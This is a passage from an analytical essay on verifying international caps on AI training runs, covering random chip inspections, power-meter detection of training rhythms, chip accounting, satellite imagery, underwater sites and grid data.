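If the register has 10 million chips, the same 4,030 chips make up 0.04% of it, and the verifier needs about 6,000 inspections a year. In both cases, inspectors examine 0.06% of the register.

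### The world's chips in 2026

Several operators could each lend a few chips to a shared run, so an audit of any one of them might find nothing. Shavit proposes treating all operators as one and sampling from all the world's chips, but this is feasible only for detecting the largest runs.

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, but the estimate it relies on is in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 very large sites had the computing power of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27% of the world's total. That implies a total of about 44 million, though some of the 60 sites were still under construction.

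There are fewer physical chips than H100-equivalents. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that roughly 800,000 of Google's chips supplied the computing power of 2 million H100s. The formula works with either unit, provided that C and a are both based on the same one. If the average chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the register and the covert run both contain 2.5 times fewer chips than H100-equivalents, so the run's share of the register is the same. The result is wrong only if someone counts physical chips but gives each the speed of an H100. An operator could still lower the chance of detection by using only the fastest chips, unless inspectors pick chips with a probability proportional to their speed.

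With 44 million H100-equivalents, the run in the example calls for about 26,000 inspections a year. Other limits give these numbers, if an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes:

| Limit (H) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 3.4 million | 3,400 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 340,000 | 340 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,170 | 34,000 | 34 |
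| 10²⁷ FLOP | 31,700 | 3,400 | 4 |

Shavit estimated that a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232 inspectors after several more years of growth in the world's chip stock. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By July 2026 the actual stock was already about 50% larger than that.

These numbers depend on the chips' speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines H100-equivalents by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while Shavit's figures are for 16-bit. This makes little difference to the size of the stock, because most chips speed up by a similar factor when they switch to 8-bit. But a covert run in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed would need only half as many chips, so the verifier would need twice as many inspections. If the run reached 40% of the 8-bit maximum, as Parshall assumes, the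 verifier would need about a fifth fewer inspections than the table gives.

The workload would also keep growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, so does the number of inspections needed for a fixed limit. If better algorithms also force governments to cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year, the number of inspections rises more than sevenfold a year.

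*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about registered chips, and predicts that monitoring will remain effective as the limit falls, although at a higher cost. But that prediction is for a system that monitors every chip individually. With random sampling, each tenfold cut in the limit requires ten times as many inspections, so a verifier with a fixed staff would have a lower chance of detection.

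### Why so few inspections are enough

Over the whole forbidden part of the run, inspectors make s × T / T_m inspections. Multiplying this by the chance that each one finds evidence gives

μ = (H / a) × (s / (C × T_m)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

The first factor is the number of forbidden chip-days. The second is the share of the register that inspectors examine each day, one chip in 600,000 in the example. T drops out of the formula because an operator who uses a tenth as many chips has to run them for ten times as long. Each inspection is then a tenth as likely to pick one of those chips, but inspectors carry out ten times as many inspections during the run.

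The cancellation is not quite exact when the run uses a large share of the register. Shavit found that for runs using up to 20% of all the chips, stretching the run, even a hundredfold, lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. In the example it falls by about half a percentage point. Shavit also proves that squeezing the run into less time on more chips can only raise the chance of detection, because it spreads the same number of records over more chips.

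The records make this possible because they let each inspection cover at least a month of a chip's activity. Without them, an inspector would learn only what the chip was doing at the moment of the visit, and a ten-day run could easily fit between two visits. The forbidden part of the run in the example leaves about 147,000 records, however the operator arranges the work, and inspectors need to find only one.

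Making a record every day instead of every ten days would reduce the number of inspections only from 60 to 57 a year. Making one every hundred days would raise it to about 220. All the chips in a run may have to wait while one of them saves its weights, so more frequent records could also slow training.

However, the inspections have to be independent draws. The chips in one server probably all work on the same job, so examining eight of them tells inspectors little more than examining one.

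### Comparison with Zhang's formula

Both calculations multiply four factors to get the expected number of detections:

| Factor | Alien signals | Forbidden training (example) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | 12,500 civilisations, largely a guess | 4,030 chips, calculated from the limit |
| Chance that a source's activity can be detected | 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁷, depending on the senders' technology | 95%, set by how often chips make records |
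| Opportunities per source per year | Unknown, because the senders decide | 0.0006 inspections, set by the verifier |
| Time | 10 years | 1 year |

The third row matters most. A civilisation may transmit only once in a thousand years, and astronomers can't change that. But an operator can't control how often inspectors come, and if it shrinks the run below the limit, the run becomes legal.

Detecting no alien signal for a decade limits only the product of Zhang's first three factors. In the chip calculation, the verifier knows or controls every factor, so finding nothing is evidence about whether the run took place. This holds only if the 95% figure is right. That figure accounts for the random timing of the records, but not for chips that give false records or inspectors who fail to recognise forbidden training. Each of these would add an unknown factor to the formula, much like Zhang's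 ξ.

### What has to be true for the sampling to work

The register must be complete, since a chip that isn't on it can't be selected for inspection. Sampling can help check whether chips are where the register places them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping documents and the final data centre's intake records, because following every chip isn't feasible. By the rule of three, 300 successful traces would show that fewer than 1% of the chips are missing. But 1% of 44 million H100-equivalents is 440,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a month. Ruling out a missing group large enough to complete the same run in a year would take about 4,200 traces.

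Some registered chips might also be exempt. AI chips have other uses, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model. Until there is one, operators would have to be allowed to leave some chips out of the scheme, and a null result would apply only to the chips left in.

The second condition is that the records are trustworthy. Chips would have to refuse any firmware that the manufacturer had not signed, and the manufacturer would have to sign only versions that make records. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. This protection would not be enough if the manufacturer secretly helped the operator, and a government might well suspect a rival country's chipmaker of doing so. If an operator found an undetectable way to switch off the records, it would presumably do so on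 every chip in the run, so inspecting more chips would not help.

Inspectors must also be able to tell permitted from forbidden training, and this is probably the least developed part of the scheme. It relies on proof of learning, in which a verifier reruns randomly or strategically chosen segments of the training. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. An operator could, for example, claim that the recorded weights were the random numbers from which training starts, or report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from the output of a known random-number generator, and the verifier could check this afterwards.

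The operator could also be required to commit to its settings and data before training starts, by storing a hash of them on the chips. It could not then invent a transcript to fit the recorded weights, because it would have to commit before knowing what those weights would be. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. This is a serious gap, since reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training leading models.

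Honest operators can fail the test too. Because of small hardware errors, a repeated segment never matches the original exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate some difference. If one inspection in a thousand still failed for innocent reasons, 34,000 inspections a year would produce 34 false alarms.

An operator who can hide chips might still want to use registered ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that someone with a small secret data centre could develop forbidden methods there and then do the large-scale training on monitored chips, because they have most of the computing power. It suggests that inspectors check training on those chips for new methods and prohibited kinds of data as well as size.

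### Detection may come too late

In Shavit's scheme, the verifier detects a run within 30 days of its end. By then the operator has a finished model and can copy the weights without anyone noticing. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Detection may justify sanctions, but it doesn't undo the training.

Inspectors would detect many violations sooner. If the forbidden part takes a year, as in the example, the chance of detection is about 44% after three months and 68% after six. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to stop a run before it passes the limit should aim to detect it at a fraction of H and inspect chips continuously. But a 90% chance of detection by the time the operator has done a tenth of the forbidden work requires 600 inspections a year instead of 60.

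A short run is harder to interrupt. A ten-day run at the largest known data centre could begin and end between two monthly rounds of inspection. Inspectors would still detect it from the records, but only afterwards. Chips that reported their hashes automatically could shorten the delay, although an operator able to tamper with them might send false reports until an inspector arrived.

Detection can deter violations even if it comes late. Shavit assumes an operator that will break the rules only if it can keep appearing to comply, and a 90% chance of exposure should deter most such operators. That risk would do less to deter a government that expected the model to give it a decisive advantage within weeks.

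### What exists so far

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that recording weights on chips was moderately feasible and one to five years away. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of the necessary security features were already common because they also protect against hackers. Many other parts did not exist yet, or no one had seriously tried to defeat them, and chips without adequate security might need replacing.

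Researchers have since built several of the parts separately. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that computes hashes of a model's weights on the chip. One version does this layer by layer, because first gathering the whole model into one block of memory would double the memory required. *WarpGuard* (2026) presents a software prototype that hashes each program's instructions before a chip runs them, then sends the hash to a verifier. Such records might help distinguish training from other work.

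Two projects from September 2026 offer ways to check the training itself. *Training Witnesses* describes a protocol and a working system for proving how a developer trained a model, using hashes and fingerprints of the data. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, a protected part of the computer repeats only some of the training steps and stops the run if the results differ too much. This is meant to certify that training protected people's private data, but it samples training steps much as an inspector would sample chips.

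None of this amounts to tamper-resistant firmware on millions of chips, and no government appears to have inspected a random sample of chips for records of training. If states don't trust the monitoring, Barnett expects them to fall back on more drastic measures. They could give each other full access to the work their chips do or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Switching the chips off would also end their permitted uses, so states would have to give up much more to keep that promise.

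## Metering power at declared data centres

Random inspections examine a tiny share of the chips each day and rely on records that the chips make themselves. A power meter avoids both weaknesses because it continuously measures the power supplied to all the chips behind it and can be installed on the supply cable, where the operator's software cannot reach it. If the meter detects no covert training run, the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how likely the meter was to detect one.

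### The rhythm of training

During training, thousands of chips compute at once and then pause to exchange results, in rounds of roughly a second. The chips use less power during the pause, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with every round. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to protect the grid from these swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Chips used for inference, running a finished model to answer users' requests, normally don't all compute and pause together, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing.

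A simpler approach would be to compare the site's total energy use with the work it has declared. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much this would reveal on an Nvidia A100 chip. The energy per arithmetic operation varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the format of the numbers, and a meter can't show which format the chip is using. In the worst case, the energy total could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because some formats allow more operations per second. Under the most favourable assumptions about what else the verifier could check, the figure fell to 5.9%. If that held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year in 16-bit arithmetic.

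### Following a beat that drifts

In a second paper from October 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the same researchers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) looked for the rhythm instead. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute windows of a site's power draw. One large training run accounted for 90% of the site's peak power in some windows, and inference accounted for that share in the others. Every window also contained eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the detector had to find one strong rhythm among several weak ones.

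The rhythm of a real run isn't perfectly regular. Every round waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested connection can change the tempo for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency then fails. Kimpson and colleagues used a method that other researchers had developed for sonar and later applied to gravitational waves:

1. Divide the window into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measure the strength of 23 possible rhythms in each, from 0.3 to 1.7 beats a second.
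2. Give each rhythm a contrast, which is the logarithm of its strength relative to the median rhythm in the same frame.
3. Find the path through the frames, with one rhythm per frame, that has the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts − steps moved between neighbouring rhythms) / 36

A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it without moving far. During inference, the path can reach high contrasts only by making large jumps, and each jump lowers the score. The alarm threshold is the score that only 1% of windows without training exceed.

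At this 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected all training runs that nobody tried to hide, except when the tempo drifted a lot, and even then it detected at least 96%. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs when the tempo was steady, but only 23% at a level of drift where the new method still detected all of them.

The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, which contains about one whole beat, the ups and downs largely cancel and detection falls to 32%. Grid operators already own instruments that are fast enough. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes these instruments as highly effective for slow swings, up to about two a second.

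### Adding up the evidence

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day on average, and at least one on 94% of days (1 − 0.99²⁸⁸). If inspectors responded to every flagged window, they would visit each innocent site almost every day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence across windows with an anytime-valid test. It works like a series of bets against the site's innocence. The verifier starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it on each window. The payout depends on p, the share of innocent windows that score at least as high as this one:

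payout = 1 / (2√p)

A window that scores among the top 1% (p = 0.01) multiplies the stake by 5, while one with a typical innocent score (p = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.71. At an innocent site these multipliers average 1, so a stake that starts at 1 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000. The test raises an alarm when the stake passes 1,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 0.1% even if the verifier checks the stake after every window and stops whenever it likes. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the test raised three false alarms, close to the two that a rate of 0.1% would give.

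The test could also catch an obvious run within ten minutes. Kimpson and colleagues compared each window with 5,000 windows of innocent activity, which limits the betting score for a single window to about 35. Two windows in a row with that score are enough to raise an alarm.

These simulations start the test when the run starts, which a real verifier couldn't do. At an innocent site the stake typically shrinks by about 18% per window, and after a day it is down to around 10⁻²⁴. A run that began then would need about an hour and a half of the highest payouts to set off the alarm, and a well-disguised run would need far longer. The verifier could restart the test every morning, but the 0.1% false-alarm rate would apply to each day separately, and roughly 30% of innocent sites would be flagged at least once a year.

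### When more observing stops helping

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. In 43 of the 46 settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of windows. It did worst on a further variant, where it missed 73%.

A verifier might hope to make up for this by watching for longer. If each window had an independent 73% chance of being missed, the chance of missing all 288 in a day would be 0.73²⁸⁸, or less than 10⁻³⁹. In fact, 13% of the runs with this disguise survived a day of the accumulating test:

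| Time watched | Runs flagged, hardest disguise | Runs flagged, next hardest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 100% |
| No time limit | About 87.5% | 100% |

The 73% is an average over runs that differ widely, so the misses are not independent. How often a disguised run sets off the detector depends largely on its tempo, which stayed the same all day in the simulations. If the detector misses a run once, it therefore tends to miss it again, much as a civilisation beyond a telescope's range stays out of range however often it transmits. Fifteen of the 200 runs set off the detector in at most 2% of windows, or about six times a day, compared with three for an innocent site.

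In 25 of the 200 runs, the stake showed no upward trend, and this test would not catch them even with unlimited time. Detection is therefore limited to about 87.5%, as some limit applies to any method that cannot see all its targets, and the test almost reaches that limit on the first day. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a site was hiding such a run could lower that to 1.4% after a day without a detection, and it would still be 1.4% after a year without one.

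The test flagged every run using the next hardest disguise within six hours, although the detector missed 55% of windows, a rate that seems similar to the one for the hardest disguise. Even the best-hidden of these runs set off the detector several times as often as an innocent site would. Whether monitoring for longer helps depends on the runs that are hardest to detect, and an average miss rate is a poor guide to those.

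The ceiling might be lower or higher in practice. A real run lasts for weeks or months, and if its tempo changed during that time, the verifier would get new chances to catch it. A better detector would also help, but perhaps not by much. When Kimpson and colleagues added up all possible paths instead of picking the best one, detection in the hardest case rose only from 28% to 36% of windows.

### The price of hiding

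Both disguises make training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small language model with 30 million weights. To match the quality of an undisguised run, the operator needed 93% more computation with the disguise that was hardest to detect and 267% more with the next hardest. Tuning the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the 93% to 81%. Nobody has tested whether these increases hold for models thousands of times larger.

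A determined government might well accept needing 93% more computation to disguise a run. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the disguised run will, in about seven months, need no more computation than an undisguised one needs today.

But the extra computation also makes the run easier to catch by inspection. In the earlier example of sampling registered chips, 60 inspections a year gave an average of 2.3 detections. With at least 93% more forbidden chip-days, the average would be at least 4.4, and the run's chance of escaping inspection would fall from 10% to 1.2% or less. If the chips' records are trustworthy and the two methods fail independently, the chance of escaping both is 13% of 1.2%, or about one in 650. Combining an imperfect meter with sparse inspections therefore looks more promising than perfecting either one.

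### Innocent rhythms and missing ones

All these detection rates come from simulated data. The training part of the data follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which is based on published measurements. The model assumes that power drops by about 30% during communication, whereas *EasyRider*'s example has a drop of 80%, so real rhythms may be stronger than the simulated ones. The inference part has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from what is known about how inference software schedules its work but did not check it against recordings.

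The false-alarm rate of 1% therefore applies only to sites that resemble the simulated innocent ones. Some innocent loads have a regular rhythm, such as a power controller that switches back and forth, an ordinary computing job that repeats a cycle, or inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, and three more elaborate classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. Accumulating evidence protects against false alarms that come and go at random, but it makes this problem worse, because a persistent innocent rhythm makes the stake grow just as training would. A verifier could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but would need access to the hardware to compile it.

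The rhythm doesn't reveal the size of a run either, so if a site is allowed to train models below the agreed limit, detecting training there does not prove a violation. The method is most useful at sites that have declared only inference.

Measurements from a real site give the idea some support, but they also show how messy the data can be. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) studied about a year of data from the grid around a 100-megawatt data centre. Its power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts were visible from outside. Engineers at first mistook them for grid instability because they noticed them just after a power line had failed. The swings repeated about 0.7 times a second in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 times a second a year later. The most common rate was 0.2 times a second, which is below the range that Kimpson and colleagues search.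 Mishra and colleagues did not identify the workload, so the swings may not have come from training runs.

Some undisguised training probably also has power swings too slow for the search to detect. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The verifier could extend the search to slower swings, but would need longer frames to measure them.

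At other sites the rhythm may disappear for innocent reasons. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the utility Southern Company limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts when they repeat 0.1 to 5 times a second. Large sites may need to install smoothing equipment to comply with such rules. *EasyRider* proposes equipment that turns a sudden drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A meter outside the building might then record no rhythm even if the site was training, so a null result would not be evidence against training. The verifier would have to put its meter between the chips and the smoothing equipment, which could mean inside the racks.

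### Measuring a single chip

Researchers have tested meters closer to the chips on real hardware, but only on one chip at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100. Using five seconds of current, a classifier built from labelled examples distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The hardest disguise was not among those examples, and the classifier detected only 48% to 88% of the training hidden this way, depending on the model. An extra rule designed for that disguise raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

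*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) took the opposite approach on the same type of chip. Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of declared work, which consisted of two stages of inference and idling. It flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of training or of disguises. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those with any of five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training among the declared inference, and the detector caught all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

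These results are much better than those for the whole-site meter, but they come from one chip and one small model, and the disguises were not tailored to the detector. The verifier would also need access to the hardware to attach probes, and would have to record every kind of work the operator declares. An alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran harmless, undeclared work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

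False alarms could be a serious problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate during inference could be higher, because the chip ran inference for only 0.475 of those hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/0.475, or about six an hour for each chip.

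A monitor may also raise no alarms because it is faulty. Kimpson's method uses two sets of recordings, one to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When he left idling out of both, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which no verifier could overlook. When he left idling out of the first set but kept it in the second, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms during declared work, so it looked like a working monitor that had found nothing. Including training in either set can have a similar effect, so the verifier has to supervise the recordings.

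The verifier can test the monitor by running some known training on the chip, much as Margot added artificial signals to his telescope data. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the blind one flagged 0.17%. But a monitor that passes this test can still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so the test runs have to be as hard to detect as the runs the verifier is worried about.

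## Finding undeclared data centres

A verifier has to find an undeclared data centre before it can inspect the site or meter its power. It can look for evidence of the site's chips, building and electricity use. The chips came from a factory whose output is roughly known, the building may be visible from above, and the electricity probably comes from a public grid. Accounting for chips limits how many an operator could be hiding in total. Satellite images limit how large any one hidden site could be, and grid data combined with random visits limit how many hidden sites there could be.

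### Counting the missing chips

The verifier can estimate the number of hidden chips by subtracting the AI chips whose owners it can identify from the total that manufacturers have sold. The estimate doesn't depend on where the chips are, so an operator can't lower it by spreading them over many buildings.

*How to Catch a GPU* tries this with figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace much of this too, which would leave around a million chips unexplained.

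A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 20,000 H100s for two years, so a million H100s could do fifty such runs at once, or a single run in about 15 days. Even this loose limit depends on tracing that nobody has yet done. The 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could not match to a company would be enough for 225 such runs at once.

Better records would help, but finding a small number by subtraction requires very precise totals. A hidden cluster of 20,000 would be 0.1% of the estimated world production of 20.2 million, so a 1% error in that estimate would be as large as ten such clusters. Existing counts are not nearly that precise. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the US think tank CSIS, estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million H100-equivalents. Both could be right if the average accelerator in China is a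 little over 40% as fast as an H100. A verifier would need counts in the same unit to tell whether any chips were missing.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Auditing those five would account for most of the world's chips. But a chip whose owner is known could still be in an undeclared building if the owner, or the owner's government, wanted it there.

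Smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing from the records of a government that is trying to control them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. If the median estimate of 660,000 is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power left no such evidence. The smuggled chips may well be in data centres that operate openly in China, so they are not evidence of covert training.

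### How much a state could divert

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China delay creating superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and that both sides are competent.

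These percentages amount to 44,000 to 620,000 of the 44 million H100-equivalents that existed in July 2026. The bottom of the range is enough for two runs of 10²⁷ FLOP over two years, and the top for about thirty. This conversion is rough because the project made its estimate for a later and much larger stock. Even so, the top of the range is within a factor of two of the roughly one million chips left over from the subtraction, which is striking for an estimate built from assumptions about a state's abilities.

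The condition "without unambiguous evidence" would still be met if American intelligence agencies had good reason to think that chips were missing but could not prove it. The estimate also covers only the diversion, not the chance that investigators would discover the project later, while it was running.

Whether 1% of the world's chips is dangerous depends on the agreement. In *AI 2040*, permitted computing power keeps growing, to about 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, while governments restrict research into better algorithms. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total, and progresses slowly because the permitted projects have so much more. Under a cap on the size of training runs, the same 500,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, and nobody who followed the rules would have a larger model.

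Chips made after an agreement begins should be easier to account for. One company, TSMC, does most of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only three companies make the fast memory they use. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore predicts that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site and, in the worst case, halt production. The hidden stock would then be limited to chips set aside before the agreement began, although better algorithms would continue to increase what an operator could do with them.

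### What satellites can see

Satellites can photograph a rival's territory without its permission, and data centres don't move, so an analyst can check the same place many times. Coverage is therefore a much smaller problem than for a radio telescope, and the difficulty is recognising a data centre in the images.

Cooling equipment is the main clue. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off around 10 megawatts of heat and would normally have rows of large cooling towers, although its building might cover only about 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a survey in which 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a shipping container, with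 air-conditioning units like those on many ordinary buildings.

The threshold of about 10 megawatts comes from a single open-source project by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 30 sites would show only that the classifier misses fewer than 10%. The sample also contained only data centres that nobody had tried to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that, with active concealment, one cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

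If satellites found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the largest run at any one hidden site would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, as calculated earlier. Four such sites working together could still reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the best public map of these sites, combines satellite images with building permits. In September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. *How to Catch a GPU* used an earlier version that covered 15%. Nearly all of the missing 56% is probably not hidden, since the project concentrates on very large sites and has been expanding quickly. But the world total is 44 million H100-equivalents, so the map leaves out almost 25 million, more than a thousand times what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs. Finding no covert cluster on the map would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

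The map does show that outsiders can study sites in countries that don't invite them. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellites have the best chance of detecting a data centre while it is being built. The largest projects take many months to go from empty land to a working site, even at their fastest, so an analyst who misses the cranes one week can see them the next. Once the building is finished, further images add little if it looks like a warehouse.

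### Underground and underwater sites

In some places, such as the seabed, a data centre would be completely hidden from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) takes as its test case an underwater training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would consist of 75 to 100 sealed containers spread over two to nine hectares, and would draw 150 to 200 megawatts through a cable from the shore.

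Small underwater data centres exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company runs commercial ones off Hainan. The Orkney servers failed at about an eighth of the usual rate, but technicians could not repair any that failed until they raised the container. Going without repairs would severely handicap a large training run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have nearly 50 a day, and many common repairs, such as cleaning or reseating an optical connector, have to be done by hand.

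Once running, the cluster would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues estimate how much it would warm the sea by dividing its heat by the heat capacity of the water flowing past:

warming = heat / (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

A cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat into a current of 0.17 metres a second would warm the water by about 0.3°C if the heat mixed to a depth of 10 metres. The water's temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5°C, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. A thermal satellite would therefore probably detect nothing unless the water was shallow or calm.

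Underwater microphones might do slightly better. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, and a sensor within 5 to 20 kilometres could pick this up. Such a sensor would usually have to be in the host country's territorial waters. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so analysts would face much the same problem as radio astronomers, who detect signals all the time and have to work out which are not from human technology.

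Building the cluster would be far more conspicuous than running it. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. Monitors can track these ships and the few shipyards able to make the containers. The chance of detection is therefore high during construction and drops afterwards, although it would rise again whenever a ship came to make repairs. If the operator finished building before monitoring began, a verifier could have missed the best chance of detection, just as an astronomer could miss a civilisation whose last broadcast had already passed the Earth.

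Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites unlikely because other hidden sites, such as old mines or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings, are easier to build and maintain. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery could help detect underground sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that they have to be close to the suspected place. This makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

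### Small sites on the electricity grid

Small sites are invisible to satellites, but they use an unusual amount of electricity. Parshall examines whether American grid data could reveal clusters as small as 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared. With its servers and cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average homes, so it would stand out on a household's meter.

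A training cluster would also stand out on a commercial meter of its own, because it runs day and night. Its load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, is close to 1. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different, but it would probably still be manageable.

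Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that the theft involved 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each with 20 to 32 kilowatts of lighting. Before smart meters, the utility recorded about 430 to 590 thefts a year, so it was probably catching a tenth of the sites annually. After it installed smart meters and began comparing their readings with measurements further up the grid, theft fell by more than 80%.

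The comparison with measurements further up the grid detects only electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss a covert operator who paid the bill. In 2021 China's government banned cryptocurrency mining and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. According to data that Parshall cites, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining dropped almost to zero that August and was back at 22% in September. The miners may have kept mining throughout and only stopped disguising their location, but either way the government had not stopped them, despite having full access to its own grid. Local officials might have tried harder to find a forbidden AI project.

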